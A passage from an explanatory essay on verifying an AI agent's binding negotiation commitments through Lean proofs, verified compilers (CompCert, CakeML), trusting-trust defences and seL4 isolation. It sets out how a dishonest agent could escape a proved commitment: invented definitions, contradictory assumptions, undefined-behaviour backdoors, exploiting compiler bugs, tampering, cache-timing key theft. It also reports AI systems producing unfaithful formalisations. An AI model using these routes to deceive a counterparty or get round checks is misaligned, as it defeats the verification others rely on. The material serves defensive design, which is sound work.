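A mismatch in the main statement or its definitions, however, can lead Lean to accept a proof of the wrong claim. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, a textbook defines *n* as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no solution, then makes a simple claim about 1/(*n* + 1). If the equation has a solution for every number, there is no such *n*, and the claim is meaningless. But Mathlib's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean takes *n* to be 0 and accepts a proof of the claim.

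A could use the same trick. Suppose A defines the deadline as the earliest time a certain bank releases the money, and the bank never releases it. If the definition returns 0 in that case, the deadline is at time 0, before the negotiation starts. A can then prove that it signs nothing below 60 until the deadline, yet it can sign anything during the negotiation.

Impossible assumptions have a similar effect. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The system translated this into Lean but specified that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Likewise, if two of A's assumptions about its system contradict each other, A can prove that it will never sign for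 less than 60 even if its program accepts 50. B can guard against this by asking for an example of a system in which all the assumptions are true.

The proof may also be about the wrong program. In another test that Tolmach and Klaus report, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude returned essentially a model from the appendix of a well-known paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. If A proves something about its own description of its program, B learns little about the program itself. Proof-carrying code avoids this problem because B's own formula generator works directly from the binary.

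Such errors are common even when nobody is trying to deceive. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of AI research in theoretical computer science, 31% of the formal theorem statements needed revision, compared with 15% of the formal proofs.

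In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean experts quickly found serious errors, and one expert could not find any target statement in one book that was free of a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no procedure can determine, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. As with Rice's theorem, the limit is on handling every case. B needs to get only one short statement right and can go through it slowly. *AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for turning mathematical research into Lean, has a useful checklist. The reader takes the English one clause at a time and finds the part of the formal statement that expresses it. Then the reader looks for anything in the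 formal statement that has no counterpart in the English, such as an extra assumption. This second check should reveal an invented definition of the deadline.

### Who should write the statement

B should write the statement, just as the recipient writes the policy in proof-carrying code, but A still has to choose the values. B could publish a form with blanks for the minimum amount, the deadline and the signing key, and A could fill them in.

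A shared standard would be better still. Few counterparties can spend a week on definitions before each negotiation, but many could rely on the same standard, and outsiders could check it for errors. The standard would also exist before A writes its program, so A could not adjust it to suit the program. Similarly, the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was in Mathlib before anybody had a proof, so nobody could adjust it to suit one. But a standard also gives a bluffing A years to look for gaps, and any gap it finds will work against everybody who uses the standard.

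Missing clauses are harder to notice than wrong ones. The researchers who proved that seL4 prevents leaks between isolated programs warned that their proof wouldn't catch leaks through parts of the processor that the kernel never reads. Murray and van Oorschot report that Anna Lyons found one within a month. When seL4 switched from one program to another, it failed to clear a small piece of the processor's state, which the first program could use to send a signal to the second. The proof was valid, but its model of the hardware didn't include that piece of state. The five clauses in the table above have gaps too. They bind A only until the deadline, so if the 100 units are still there the next day, B can wait until then and A can agree to an even split. A could also sign for 60 and then give 10 back, unless the definition of a deal covers gifts.

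### Programs that wait for a proof about each other

A commitment can also depend on the other side's program. Suppose A and B exchange programs, and each program agrees to an even split if it finds a proof that the other will agree, but otherwise refuses. Both programs agree, though it might seem that each would wait for the other and both would refuse. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a question of this kind to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95% expected refusal.

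*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses Löb's theorem to show that two programs will both agree if each is written to agree when it finds a proof that the other agrees. By the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be "both programs agree". If S is provable, each program finds a proof that the other agrees, so both agree and S is true. This reasoning can itself be proved from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem S is provable, and both programs find the proof. The programs don't have to be identical or written in the same programming language.

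Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Critch (2016) proved a version for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length, and showed that they agree if the limit is high enough, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since checked such results in Lean, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

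The outcome depends on what each program does by default. Critch and colleagues show that if each program agrees unless it finds a proof that the other will refuse, both refuse. The argument is the same as before, with S as "both programs refuse".

These results assume that each side sees the program the other actually runs. If A has a second key, B's program may correctly prove that A's program agrees to an even split, and A can still refuse to honor the split.

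## Does a proof about the source code still hold for the compiled program?

A's proof that its haggling program never accepts less than 60 is about lines of source code, such as "if *x* ≥ *d*, output accept". If the compiler mistranslates one comparison, the compiled program may accept 50 even though the proof is valid.

### A backdoor that appears in no source code

Somebody can also rig a compiler on purpose. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), who helped create the Unix operating system, described planting a bug in its C compiler that put a backdoor into the program that checks passwords.

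Thompson altered the compiler's source in two ways. The first alteration made the compiler recognize the login program and compile it so that it also accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both alterations into the result. He compiled the altered source once, installed the binary, and removed the alterations from the source. After that, the login program and the compiler both had clean source code, but every compiler people built from the clean source with that binary still put the backdoor into the login program.

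Thompson used a harmless example to explain how a binary can contain something that its source doesn't. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. Once a compiler has been built from source that defines \v as 11, the source can be changed to define \v as \v, because the existing binary already translates it to 11. The number then passes from one binary to the next, even though the source no longer contains it.

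In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (ACSAC 2005), Wheeler traces the trusting trust attack to a 1974 publication by Karger and Schell. He says Thompson used it to gain complete control over another system, whose owners never noticed.

In a negotiation, B might compile A's source and compare the result with A's binary. If A and B use the same rigged compiler, the binaries match, and both accept 50.

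Wheeler's defense, which he calls diverse double-compiling, brings in an unrelated compiler. Let *s* be the source of the suspect compiler and K its binary, which people normally build by compiling *s* with K itself. B takes a different compiler, T, and does the following:

1. B compiles *s* with T, which gives a new compiler, K1. Its machine code looks different from K's, because T produced it, but it should do the same job.
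2. B compiles *s* with K1, which gives K2.
3. B compares K2 with K, bit by bit.

If K has not been tampered with, K and K1 translate every program the same way, so they turn *s* into identical files. If K contains Thompson's alterations, the files differ because K2 lacks them. Wheeler (2009) works this out in full in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, and concludes that K corresponds to its source code if the files are identical and certain assumptions hold.

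The test assumes that T doesn't insert the same backdoor and that compiling the same source twice gives the same file. The second assumption fails for a compiler that writes the date into its output. B can make the first assumption safer by repeating the test with several compilers, since an attacker would have to rig all of them.

A match doesn't show that the compiler is correct, though. If *s* contains a mistake, K and K2 both contain it.

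### How often compilers make mistakes

A can also benefit if it finds a program that some compiler translates wrongly, by mistake, in A's favor. A can then show B the source, prove the source correct, and later blame the compiler.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how common such mistakes were. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each of which prints a checksum of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the binaries. If one binary printed a different checksum from the others, the compiler that made it was probably at fault.

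This only works if each program has exactly one correct output. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior, operations that have no meaning in the language, so the compiled program may do anything. It also leaves 52 choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments. Csmith analyzes each program while writing it and adds run-time checks, so that the program never does anything undefined and its output doesn't depend on the compiler's choices.

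In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Csmith found both kinds of error in each commercial compiler within a few hours.

Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimization off. Programmers often blame the optimizer, the part of a compiler that makes code faster, and switch it off when correctness matters, but that does not remove every compiler bug.

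One of the bugs affected a comparison, which is the most important operation in a commitment program. A three-line function stored 1 in one variable and 255 in another, and returned whether the first was larger. The version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04 compiled it to return true.

The crash rates of GCC and LLVM both fell at least a thousandfold over the versions that Yang and colleagues tested. But Csmith generates its test programs at random, whereas A could write thousands of variants of its commitment program, compile them all, and show B one that the compiler translated incorrectly.

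### What CompCert's theorem guarantees

CompCert is a verified compiler, meaning it comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program does. It translates most of C into assembly language for several common processors. Xavier Leroy has led the project since 2005.

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, defines what the proof has to show. An *observable behavior* of a program is the sequence of its inputs and outputs, together with how the run ends: the program finishes, runs forever, or "goes wrong" by doing something undefined. A program is *safe* if none of its possible behaviors goes wrong. Let S be the source program and C the compiled one. The theorem is:

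If the compiler turns a source program S into a compiled program C without reporting an error, and S is safe, then every observable behavior of C is also an observable behavior of S.

For the haggling program, the observable behavior is the list of offers it reads and answers it gives. Suppose A has proved that the source is safe and never accepts less than 60. If the binary accepted 50 in some run, then by the theorem the source could also accept 50, which contradicts A's proof. The same argument works for any property of observable behavior. CompCert's manual states this result for both safety and liveness properties, so a proof that the program accepts the next offer of at least 60 also holds for the binary.

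However, execution time and memory use are not observable behaviors. A binary that takes a week to answer can satisfy the theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee that B gets an answer by the deadline.

The theorem doesn't require the binary to have every behavior of the source, because C often allows more than one. If a program adds the results of two functions and each function prints something, C lets the compiler decide which function runs first, so the binary has only one of the two behaviors. A can't exploit this choice. If the program accepts 50 in one order and refuses it in the other, A can't prove that the source never accepts 50, because one of its allowed behaviors does.

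A compiler that reports an error for every program would also satisfy the theorem, just as a program that refuses every offer satisfies the floor clause. Leroy calls such a compiler verified, "although useless". Ordinary testing is needed to check whether CompCert compiles the programs people want.

B only needs the compiler to preserve the one property B wants. Leroy gives the example of a program that has to print a prime number. If the source prints 7 and the binary prints 11, the binary still meets the specification. But a proof that the compiler preserves only that property might have to be redone when the specification changes. CompCert preserves all observable behavior, so the same compiler proof works for whatever B asks A to prove.

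### A separate proof for each pass

CompCert translates a program in 15 passes, through 8 intermediate languages between C and assembly. Each pass makes a fairly small change, such as replacing a calculation with its result, and has its own proof. If every pass preserves the program's behavior, so does the whole chain.

The proofs use a method called simulation. For each pass, the researchers define when a state of the program before the pass *matches* a state of the program after it. They then prove three things:

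- The two programs start in matching states.
- Whenever the old program takes a step from a state that matches one of the new program's, the new program can take zero or more steps that have the same inputs and outputs and lead to a matching state again.
- If the old program has finished, the new program in a matching state has finished with the same result.

Consider a pass that replaces 30 + 30 by 60:

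| Old program | New program |
|---|---|
| *t* := 30 | |
| *d* := *t* + *t* | *d* := 60 |
| if *x* ≥ *d*, accept | if *x* ≥ *d*, accept |

When the old program sets *t* to 30, the new program does nothing. The states still match, because matching at this point requires only that *t* is 30 and that the new program is about to set *d*. On the next line both programs set *d* to 60. They then make the same comparison and give the same answer.

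If the new program may do nothing while the old one takes a step, then a new program that has stopped could match an old one that runs forever without output. To rule this out, the proof assigns a whole number, called a measure, to each state of the old program and shows that it falls whenever the new program does nothing. The measure can't go below zero, so the new program has to take a step eventually. In the example, the measure could be the count of old lines still to run before the new program's next instruction. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT*, a 2022 paper that builds on CompCert, describes the version with a measure as the most general of CompCert's simulation diagrams.

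These simulation proofs show that every behavior of a safe source program is also a behavior of the binary, but the theorem needs the reverse. Leroy obtains it by separately proving that assembly programs are deterministic, meaning that they always do the same thing given the same inputs. The binary therefore has only one behavior. Since the source has at least one behavior and the binary shares it, that must be the binary's only behavior. Leroy used this approach because it is generally easier to start from each source step and find matching machine instructions than to start from the instructions.

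### Proving a checker instead of the whole pass

Some parts of a compiler search for a good answer among many, and it is easier to prove that a program checks the answer correctly than to prove the search itself correct. CompCert uses such a checker for register allocation, which decides which variables to keep in the processor's few registers. The main restriction is that two variables can't share a register if the program needs both at the same time and their values differ. Checking an allocation is fairly simple, even though finding a good one is difficult.

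CompCert computes a register allocation with unverified code, then checks it with a checker that has been proved correct. If the allocation fails the check, CompCert reports an error instead of producing wrong code. According to CompCert's release history, the register allocator has worked this way since version 2.0 in 2013.

Translation validation checks after each compilation that the output matches the source. Leroy proves that an unverified compiler followed by a verified checker gives the same guarantee as a verified compiler. The checker can't recognize every correct translation, for much the same reason that no procedure can judge every program, so it has to reject any translation it can't confirm.

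### Who compiles the program

B shouldn't take A's word that a binary came from CompCert. The easiest remedy is for B to compile A's source with CompCert and compare the resulting binary, to which the theorem applies, with whatever A claims to run. The CompCert binary is about 10% slower than one from GCC at its first level of optimization, but that matters little for a program that judges a few offers.

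If A doesn't want to show B the source, A can instead send a proof about the binary, as in proof-carrying code. Leroy describes how to make such a proof using a verified compiler. CompCert's correctness proof is written in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq), which treats a proof of an implication as a function, as Necula and Lee's notation does. Given a proof that the compiler turns source program S into compiled program C and a proof that S meets a specification, this function returns a proof that C meets it.

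This proof would be huge, since it contains the correctness proof for all source programs, not just A's. As described, it also contains S, so A would have to find a way to leave the source out. Leroy suggests that one could perhaps specialize the proof to a single program, and calls the construction possible "at least theoretically". If A is willing to show its source, B should just compile it itself.

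### Hiding a way out in undefined behavior

CompCert's theorem covers only safe programs, which gives A a place to hide a way out. Take the corrected haggling program, in which the demand *d* is always 60, and suppose A adds a log of refused offers:

1. Set *d* to 60 and *n* to 0, and reserve ten memory cells, log[0] to log[9].
2. Repeat lines 3 to 5 until the deadline.
3. Read the next offer, *x*.
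4. If *x* ≥ *d*, output "accept *x*" and stop.
5. Otherwise output "refuse", set log[*n*] to *x*, and add 1 to *n*.

*d* can change from 60 even though only line 1 seems to set it. The eleventh refused offer goes into log[10], which doesn't exist. In C this is undefined behavior, and a compiled program will typically write to whatever memory comes after the log. If the compiler has put *d* there and the eleventh offer was 50, *d* becomes 50, and the program accepts 50 the next time B offers it.

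A can find out beforehand where its compiler puts *d*. If B discovers the flaw, A can call it an honest mistake, since writing past the end of an array is among the most common errors in C.

*The structure of CompCert*, by AbsInt, which sells the compiler, gives a similar example in which a program writes to the third cell of a two-cell array. The write may land in unused memory and do no harm. It may overwrite the address at which the program should continue, with unpredictable effects. Or the compiler may delete the write because the program never uses the array again. All three results are consistent with the theorem. In AbsInt's slightly different wording of the guarantee, the binary may also "improve" on the source by replacing undefined behavior with something more defined. That wording allows a binary that accepts 50, to B's disadvantage, because accepting 50 is more defined than what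 the source does.

Undefined behavior can also remove a safeguard. A final test that turns any acceptance below 60 into a refusal would make A's proof easier, but the compiled program must still perform that test. Yang and colleagues mention a case from Native Client, Google's system for running untrusted code safely. After a routine rewrite, the code shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places. Because that shift is undefined, the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that does nothing.

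B can close this gap by requiring A to prove that the source is safe. Leroy includes this requirement in his definition of a specification, which must exclude every behavior that goes wrong. Under that definition, A can't prove that the program with the log meets its specification, because eleven low offers make the program go wrong.

The definition of C in A's proof must also agree with the one in the compiler's proof. Suppose A uses a definition in which writing outside an array has no effect. Then A can validly prove that *d* stays at 60, but CompCert's theorem guarantees nothing about the binary. Even honest experts worry about such mismatches. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of seL4, as saying that his team can't be certain CompCert makes the same assumptions about C as their proofs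 do. The seL4 team validates the output of GCC instead.

B can also look for undefined behavior without A's help. Astrée, a tool sold by AbsInt, analyzes C programs and reports every run-time error that might occur. It sometimes reports errors that can't happen, but if it reports none, the program has none. B could refuse any program that triggers a warning and leave A to write a simpler one.

### What B still has to trust

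By the CompCert manual's estimate, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimizations, have been proved correct. Most of the bugs people have found are in the other 10%.

Csmith found six cases in which CompCert silently produced wrong code because of errors in its front end, which reads the C text and simplifies it. One again involved a comparison. The program tested whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that is always 0 or 1, and the code compiled by CompCert 1.6 gave the result "no". Two other bugs produced instructions containing numbers too large for the processor's format, and the next tool in the chain rejected those instructions. Leroy then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler for which Csmith couldn't find wrong code, although Yang and colleagues had spent about six years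 of processor time trying.

Monniaux and Boulmé later reviewed everything that CompCert's proof does not cover. They also examined CompCert-KVX, a variant with more optimizations and support for another processor.

| What B has to trust | An error that Monniaux and Boulmé report |
|---|---|
| The front end gives the C text its correct meaning | CompCert confused two variables with the same name and reserved 3 bytes instead of 4 |
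| CompCert correctly expands compound operations into instructions | An operation that copies memory became wrong code on four types of processor |
| CompCert writes out the instructions it has chosen | CompCert-KVX wrote "and" where it had chosen "not and" |
| The formal description of the processor is accurate | CompCert-KVX assumed that certain invalid reads return 0, though they can return other values |
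| The assembler and linker, made by others, correctly produce the final binary | None |
| Coq's proof checker is sound, and Coq correctly translates CompCert into a program that can run | None that affected CompCert's output |

None of the errors were in the verified parts, and most were in the code that expands and writes out instructions. Monniaux and Boulmé think ordinary, systematic testing would have caught many of them. They suggest that researchers have paid too much attention to the last row of the table and too little to the routine parts where the bugs are.

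Some errors were harmless only by luck. CompCert's description of certain operations left out some of the registers they overwrite. No program was compiled incorrectly, because CompCert never kept anything important in those registers at the time. But a developer could have added a common optimization that uses one of them, proved it correct from the faulty description, and shipped a compiler that produces wrong code.

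The later release notes follow the same pattern. NewReleases' *CompCert 3.3* (2018), a copy of the notes for that version, lists a bug that produced wrong code for unions with several bit fields, which pack small numbers together. In 2021 the developers moved bit fields into the verified part of the compiler. NewReleases also records that version 3.14 (2024) corrected a wrong instruction on Windows. Its *CompCert 3.17* lists fixes from February 2026 to how the front end handles "switch" statements, which choose between cases, and to calculations the compiler does before the program runs.

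A few compiler bugs in rare features hardly matter to a company that builds aircraft, because its programmers are unlikely to run into them. CompCert's developers reported in March 2026 that it had been qualified for a flight computer on ATR 42/72 aircraft, and that compiler use had earned credit toward certification of critical avionics software for the first time. But if A is bluffing, it would look for bugs in the release notes and write a program that triggers one, in case B uses an old version of the compiler.

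B can make this harder by using the newest version and accepting only programs in a plain subset of C. The builders of a control system for nuclear plants similarly avoid CompCert's unproved extensions, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026). For the last steps, AbsInt's Valex tool compares the finished binary with the instructions that CompCert chose, but AbsInt lists support only for PowerPC processors.

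### A verified compiler that compiles itself

Thompson's attack is still possible against CompCert. Its developers wrote most of it in Coq, which translates their code into OCaml. An ordinary OCaml compiler then turns the OCaml code into the program B runs. If somebody has rigged that compiler, B may have a bad copy of CompCert even though the proof is valid.

CakeML closes this gap. It is a verified compiler for a language close to Standard ML, which Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen and colleagues introduced in 2014. Inside a proof assistant, the compiler is a mathematical function from source code to machine code. The researchers used the proof assistant to apply this function to the compiler's own source by logical steps, which produced both a binary and a theorem that the function returns exactly that binary. CakeML's correctness theorem applies to every source program, including the compiler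 itself, so the binary does what the function does.

B therefore doesn't need to trust a separate compiler or a translation out of the proof assistant. A backdoor like Thompson's would change the binary, and the theorem would not apply to the changed binary. But the proof assistant is also a compiled program, so B still has to trust that it runs correctly.

Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that generating machine code directly from a proof assistant is always safer. It requires an accurate description of the processor and its conventions, which is easy to get wrong. CakeML once had trouble with oversized numbers in instructions for one processor, much as CompCert did. Many people use the OCaml compiler every day and would notice its errors, while few use a code generator built for a handful of verified projects. This argument is good for accidental errors but weaker against A, who would look for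 errors that everyday use doesn't reveal.

### Two contracts that hold money

Compiler bugs have already caused programs that hold money to misbehave even though their source code was correct. Programmers usually write contracts for the Ethereum blockchain in a language such as Solidity or Vyper, then compile them to bytecode, the simple machine language in which they run.

Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, keeps its funds in contracts called pools, some of them written in the language Vyper. A pool may pay another contract, whose code runs at once and can call the pool again before the pool has finished updating its records. To prevent this, the programmers put a lock on the sensitive functions. While one of them is running, nobody should be able to start another with the same lock.

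Several releases of the Vyper compiler gave each function its own lock, even when the source code correctly specified a shared one. Someone withdrawing money from a pool could therefore call another function partway through, while the pool's records were out of date. In July 2023, attackers used this bug to take tens of millions of dollars from several pools. A valid proof that the lock worked in the source code would not have prevented the theft.

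Ethereum's deposit contract had more protection. It takes deposits from people who want to help run the network, so an error could have been extremely expensive. Daejun Park, Yi Zhang and Grigore Rosu verified the contract in 2020, before it went into use. They proved that its method of recording deposits was correct, and then that the compiled bytecode carried out this method, so that nobody would have to trust the compiler. They found several serious problems, some caused by bugs in the Vyper compiler that a proof about the source alone would have missed.

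If A gives B a proof of this kind, it doesn't matter which compiler A used, or whether somebody rigged it.

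## Can the operating system or the hardware undo a proved program?

While A's program runs, its demand of 60 is stored in memory. Other software that can write to that memory can change the 60 to 50, and the program will then accept an even split even though its binary is correct. Software that can read the program's memory can copy the signing key and sign a deal for 50 itself. A's proof rules out neither attack, because it assumes that only the program changes its memory and doesn't cover what other software can read.

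The biggest danger is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the processor and can reach all of the memory. An attacker who exploits one error in the kernel can reach every program on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and therefore thousands of errors (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had built working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, for about $1,280 each, and that each attack gives an ordinary program full control of the machine. The same month, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) described eight more such attacks by a Microsoft team. If A administers the machine, it doesn't need a flaw, because Linux lets an administrator read and change any program's memory.

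### A compartment for the program and its key

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it leaves device drivers, file systems and most other services to ordinary programs outside the kernel. That keeps it small enough to verify. It places programs in separate compartments, and each compartment can do only what its *capabilities* allow. A capability is a token for one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, that also fixes what the holder may do with the object. The kernel stores the tokens itself, so programs can't forge them.

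A could put the commitment program and the signing key in one compartment. The agent that wrote the program would go in a second compartment, and its only capability over the program would be to send it messages. A third compartment would hold the network driver, which receives B's offers and sends out the signed answers. The program should generate the key itself after it starts, since A could keep a copy of any key it installed.

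The agent can send the program any messages it likes, including forged offers. This doesn't help it get a deal for 50, because A proved that the program never accepts less than 60, whatever sequence of messages it receives.

When seL4 starts, it gives the capabilities for all free memory to an initial process, which divides the memory among the compartments. Whoever holds the original capability for a piece of memory can later revoke everything built from it. If the agent held the original capability for the program's memory, it could delete the program during the negotiation. B therefore needs to see the initial process's plan for distributing capabilities. Developers can write such plans in a formal language called capDL, and a plan for three compartments would be short.

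### From access rights to machine code

The agent could overwrite the 60 if the kernel's rules had a loophole, the C code broke those rules, or the compiler had mistranslated the C code. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, separate proofs cover all three.

An abstract specification describes what each kernel operation does but not how the code does it. From this specification, researchers proved *integrity*, meaning that a compartment can change data only if its capabilities authorize it. This takes a proof because programs can derive new capabilities from old ones and pass them on, so a series of permitted steps might have given the agent write access to the program's memory. Researchers also proved *confidentiality*, meaning that a compartment can't obtain data without authorization, which protects the key. A third property, *availability*, prevents one compartment from interfering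 with another's access to resources. For example, the agent can't use up the kernel's memory, because a program that requests something from the kernel has to supply the memory for it from its own share.

seL4's main theorem, *functional correctness*, is that the C code does only what the specification allows. The proof would have failed if a programmer had forgotten to check a capability before a write.

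The seL4 team uses translation validation to verify the binary. Automatic tools prove that the binary GCC produced behaves as the C code is defined to behave in the functional correctness proof. Together, the three steps extend the proofs of integrity and confidentiality from the specification to the machine code.

The security theorems have conditions, however. Integrity requires that the plan not give isolated compartments write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between *domains*, groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a schedule, so the program and the agent need separate domains. Until 2026, developers had to build one fixed schedule into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, added and verified a way to load new schedules while the system runs. The agent must not control this feature, or it could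 leave the program no time to answer before the deadline.

### Which versions have which proofs

Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that someone who has downloaded seL4 doesn't necessarily have a verified kernel. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) lists 29 boards and types of PC that seL4 runs on. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* covers only seven of them, most just for functional correctness. The table combines the Foundation's list with two more recent proofs that Proofcraft reported and with the binary proof that Heiser (2021) announced in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*.

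| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code | Verified set-up from a capDL plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2021 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V with time budgets | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No | Started |
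| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes, except a shortcut for common messages | No | No | No |

All of these proofs cover a kernel running on a single processor core. The best choice for B is the Sabre Lite, a small board with an old type of processor. The verified kernel for this board doesn't support virtual machines, so A couldn't run a whole Linux system next to the program, as it could on 64-bit Arm. A large AI system wouldn't fit on such a board anyway, so A would probably run its agent on another computer and connect it to the board by cable.

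The version with time budgets would help B with the deadline, because it can guarantee a program a share of the processor's time however busy the other compartments are. Heiser adds that researchers have recently calculated the longest time seL4 can take for any operation on certain RISC-V processors. With that guarantee and that limit, A could show that its program answers within a given time, provided that A leaves the machine on.

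### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists all the assumptions behind the seL4 proofs. The right-hand column below shows how a dishonest host, meaning an A that owns the machine and wants to escape its commitment, might use each one.

| Assumption | What a dishonest host could try |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code are correct. | Search them for an error that lets one compartment affect another when the kernel switches between them. |
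| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel correctly. | Load an altered kernel, or give the agent an extra capability at the start. |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly. | Find a case in which the processor uses an outdated entry, so that the agent reaches memory it should have lost. |
| The kernel's own memory accesses work in a standard way. | Look for a necessary condition that the researchers overlooked. |
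| No device reads or writes memory directly, or such devices behave. | Have a network card copy the key or overwrite the 60. |
| The hardware works as specified, and nobody has tampered with it. | Tamper with it. |
| For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can leak. | Measure how long things take. |

On the fourth item, the Foundation admits that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". The proofs also rely on the proof checker in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant the researchers used to write most of them.

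Network cards are a practical problem because many of them write incoming data, such as B's offers, straight into memory, bypassing the protection that the kernel controls. Hardware called an IOMMU can restrict a card to certain addresses, but none of the verified configurations takes it into account. The Foundation's remedy is to verify the driver, which tells the card where to write. That may be feasible, since Heiser mentions a fast driver of 569 lines for one network controller, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. A could also use a plain serial cable and have the processor copy every byte. That would be slow, but an offer is only a few bytes long.

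The proofs don't protect B against tampering. For example, changing one binary digit turns a demand for 60 (111100) into a demand for 44 (101100), and a program that demands 44 accepts an even split. Heiser lists radiation, running the processor too fast, and Rowhammer among the ways to cause such errors. Rowhammer is an attack that reads some memory cells so often that neighboring cells change, so even software in the agent's compartment might be able to carry it out on a vulnerable board.

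### Where the errors have been

According to the Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness error in seL4's verified code since the researchers finished that proof in 2009. In the same period, people have found small errors in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the code that manages the hardware.

Recent releases fit this pattern. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists three security fixes. Two of them affected verified configurations, and both corrected errors in code that the proofs assume to be correct. On 32-bit Arm, a program could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to tidy the cache for a page of memory that was no longer in use. In the mode that supports virtual machines, an error in switching between programs meant that one guest operating system could overwrite a register belonging to another.

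Neither would have let A's program accept 50. The crash would only have stopped the program from answering, and causing it required capabilities for managing memory that A's agent has no reason to hold.

The third error was much worse, but it affected only an unverified configuration. On 64-bit Intel processors, a virtual machine could take over the kernel if the program supervising the virtual machine cooperated. In most systems, needing that cooperation is a serious obstacle for an attacker, but A would own both the virtual machine and its supervisor and could easily make them cooperate. A could have truthfully told B that its program was running on seL4 and still been able to change the 60.

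The developers then audited the code that the proofs don't cover and released the resulting fixes in version 17.0.0. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic in its *seL4 News* for reporting some of the problems. A can search the same code with similar tools, so B should insist on the latest version.

### Leaks through timing

The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) explains how information can leak through the cache, a small, fast memory that programs share and where the processor keeps recently used data. If the commitment program pushes some of the agent's data out of the cache, the agent's next read of that data is slow, which reveals roughly which part of memory the program used. Some signing software reads different parts of memory depending on the digits of the key. An agent that takes these measurements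 over enough signatures might work out the key and sign for 50 itself.

*Time protection* is a set of measures against this. The kernel divides the large cache so that each domain has its own part. The small caches next to the processor core can't be divided, so the kernel clears them whenever it switches to another domain. Clearing takes longer when there is more to clear, and the duration would itself reveal information, so the kernel always waits until a fixed time has passed. Researchers built time protection into a version of seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors in 2019, and later moved it to RISC-V.

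Proving that time protection works is taking longer. In 2023, Sison and colleagues published a formal definition of it for operating systems. They planned to add a record of every address the kernel touches to the abstract specification, prove that the kernel touches only addresses belonging to the current domain, and then extend the result to the C code. They were still working on this in June 2026. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm that Proofcraft completed that August doesn't cover timing.

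The planned proof also begins with domains that never communicate, but A's agent has to send messages to the program. Sison discusses this case, where information may flow one way but not back. If the two domains share a page of memory for messages, the sender can tell from its own read times when the receiver has used the page. A 2025 thesis by Varun Sethu compared remedies on seL4. Copying each message between separate pages was slow, reserving part of the cache for messages wasted space, and pushing the shared data out of the cache with extra reads still leaked information. The team now uses a RISC-V processor that can clear one part of its large cache without clearing the rest.

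A could copy the messages, since offers are few and short. Running the agent on a separate computer removes the shared cache, but the agent can still time the program's answers. Signing software that performs the same steps whatever the key is would remove most of what the agent could learn from that timing.

### Bugs in the code around a proof

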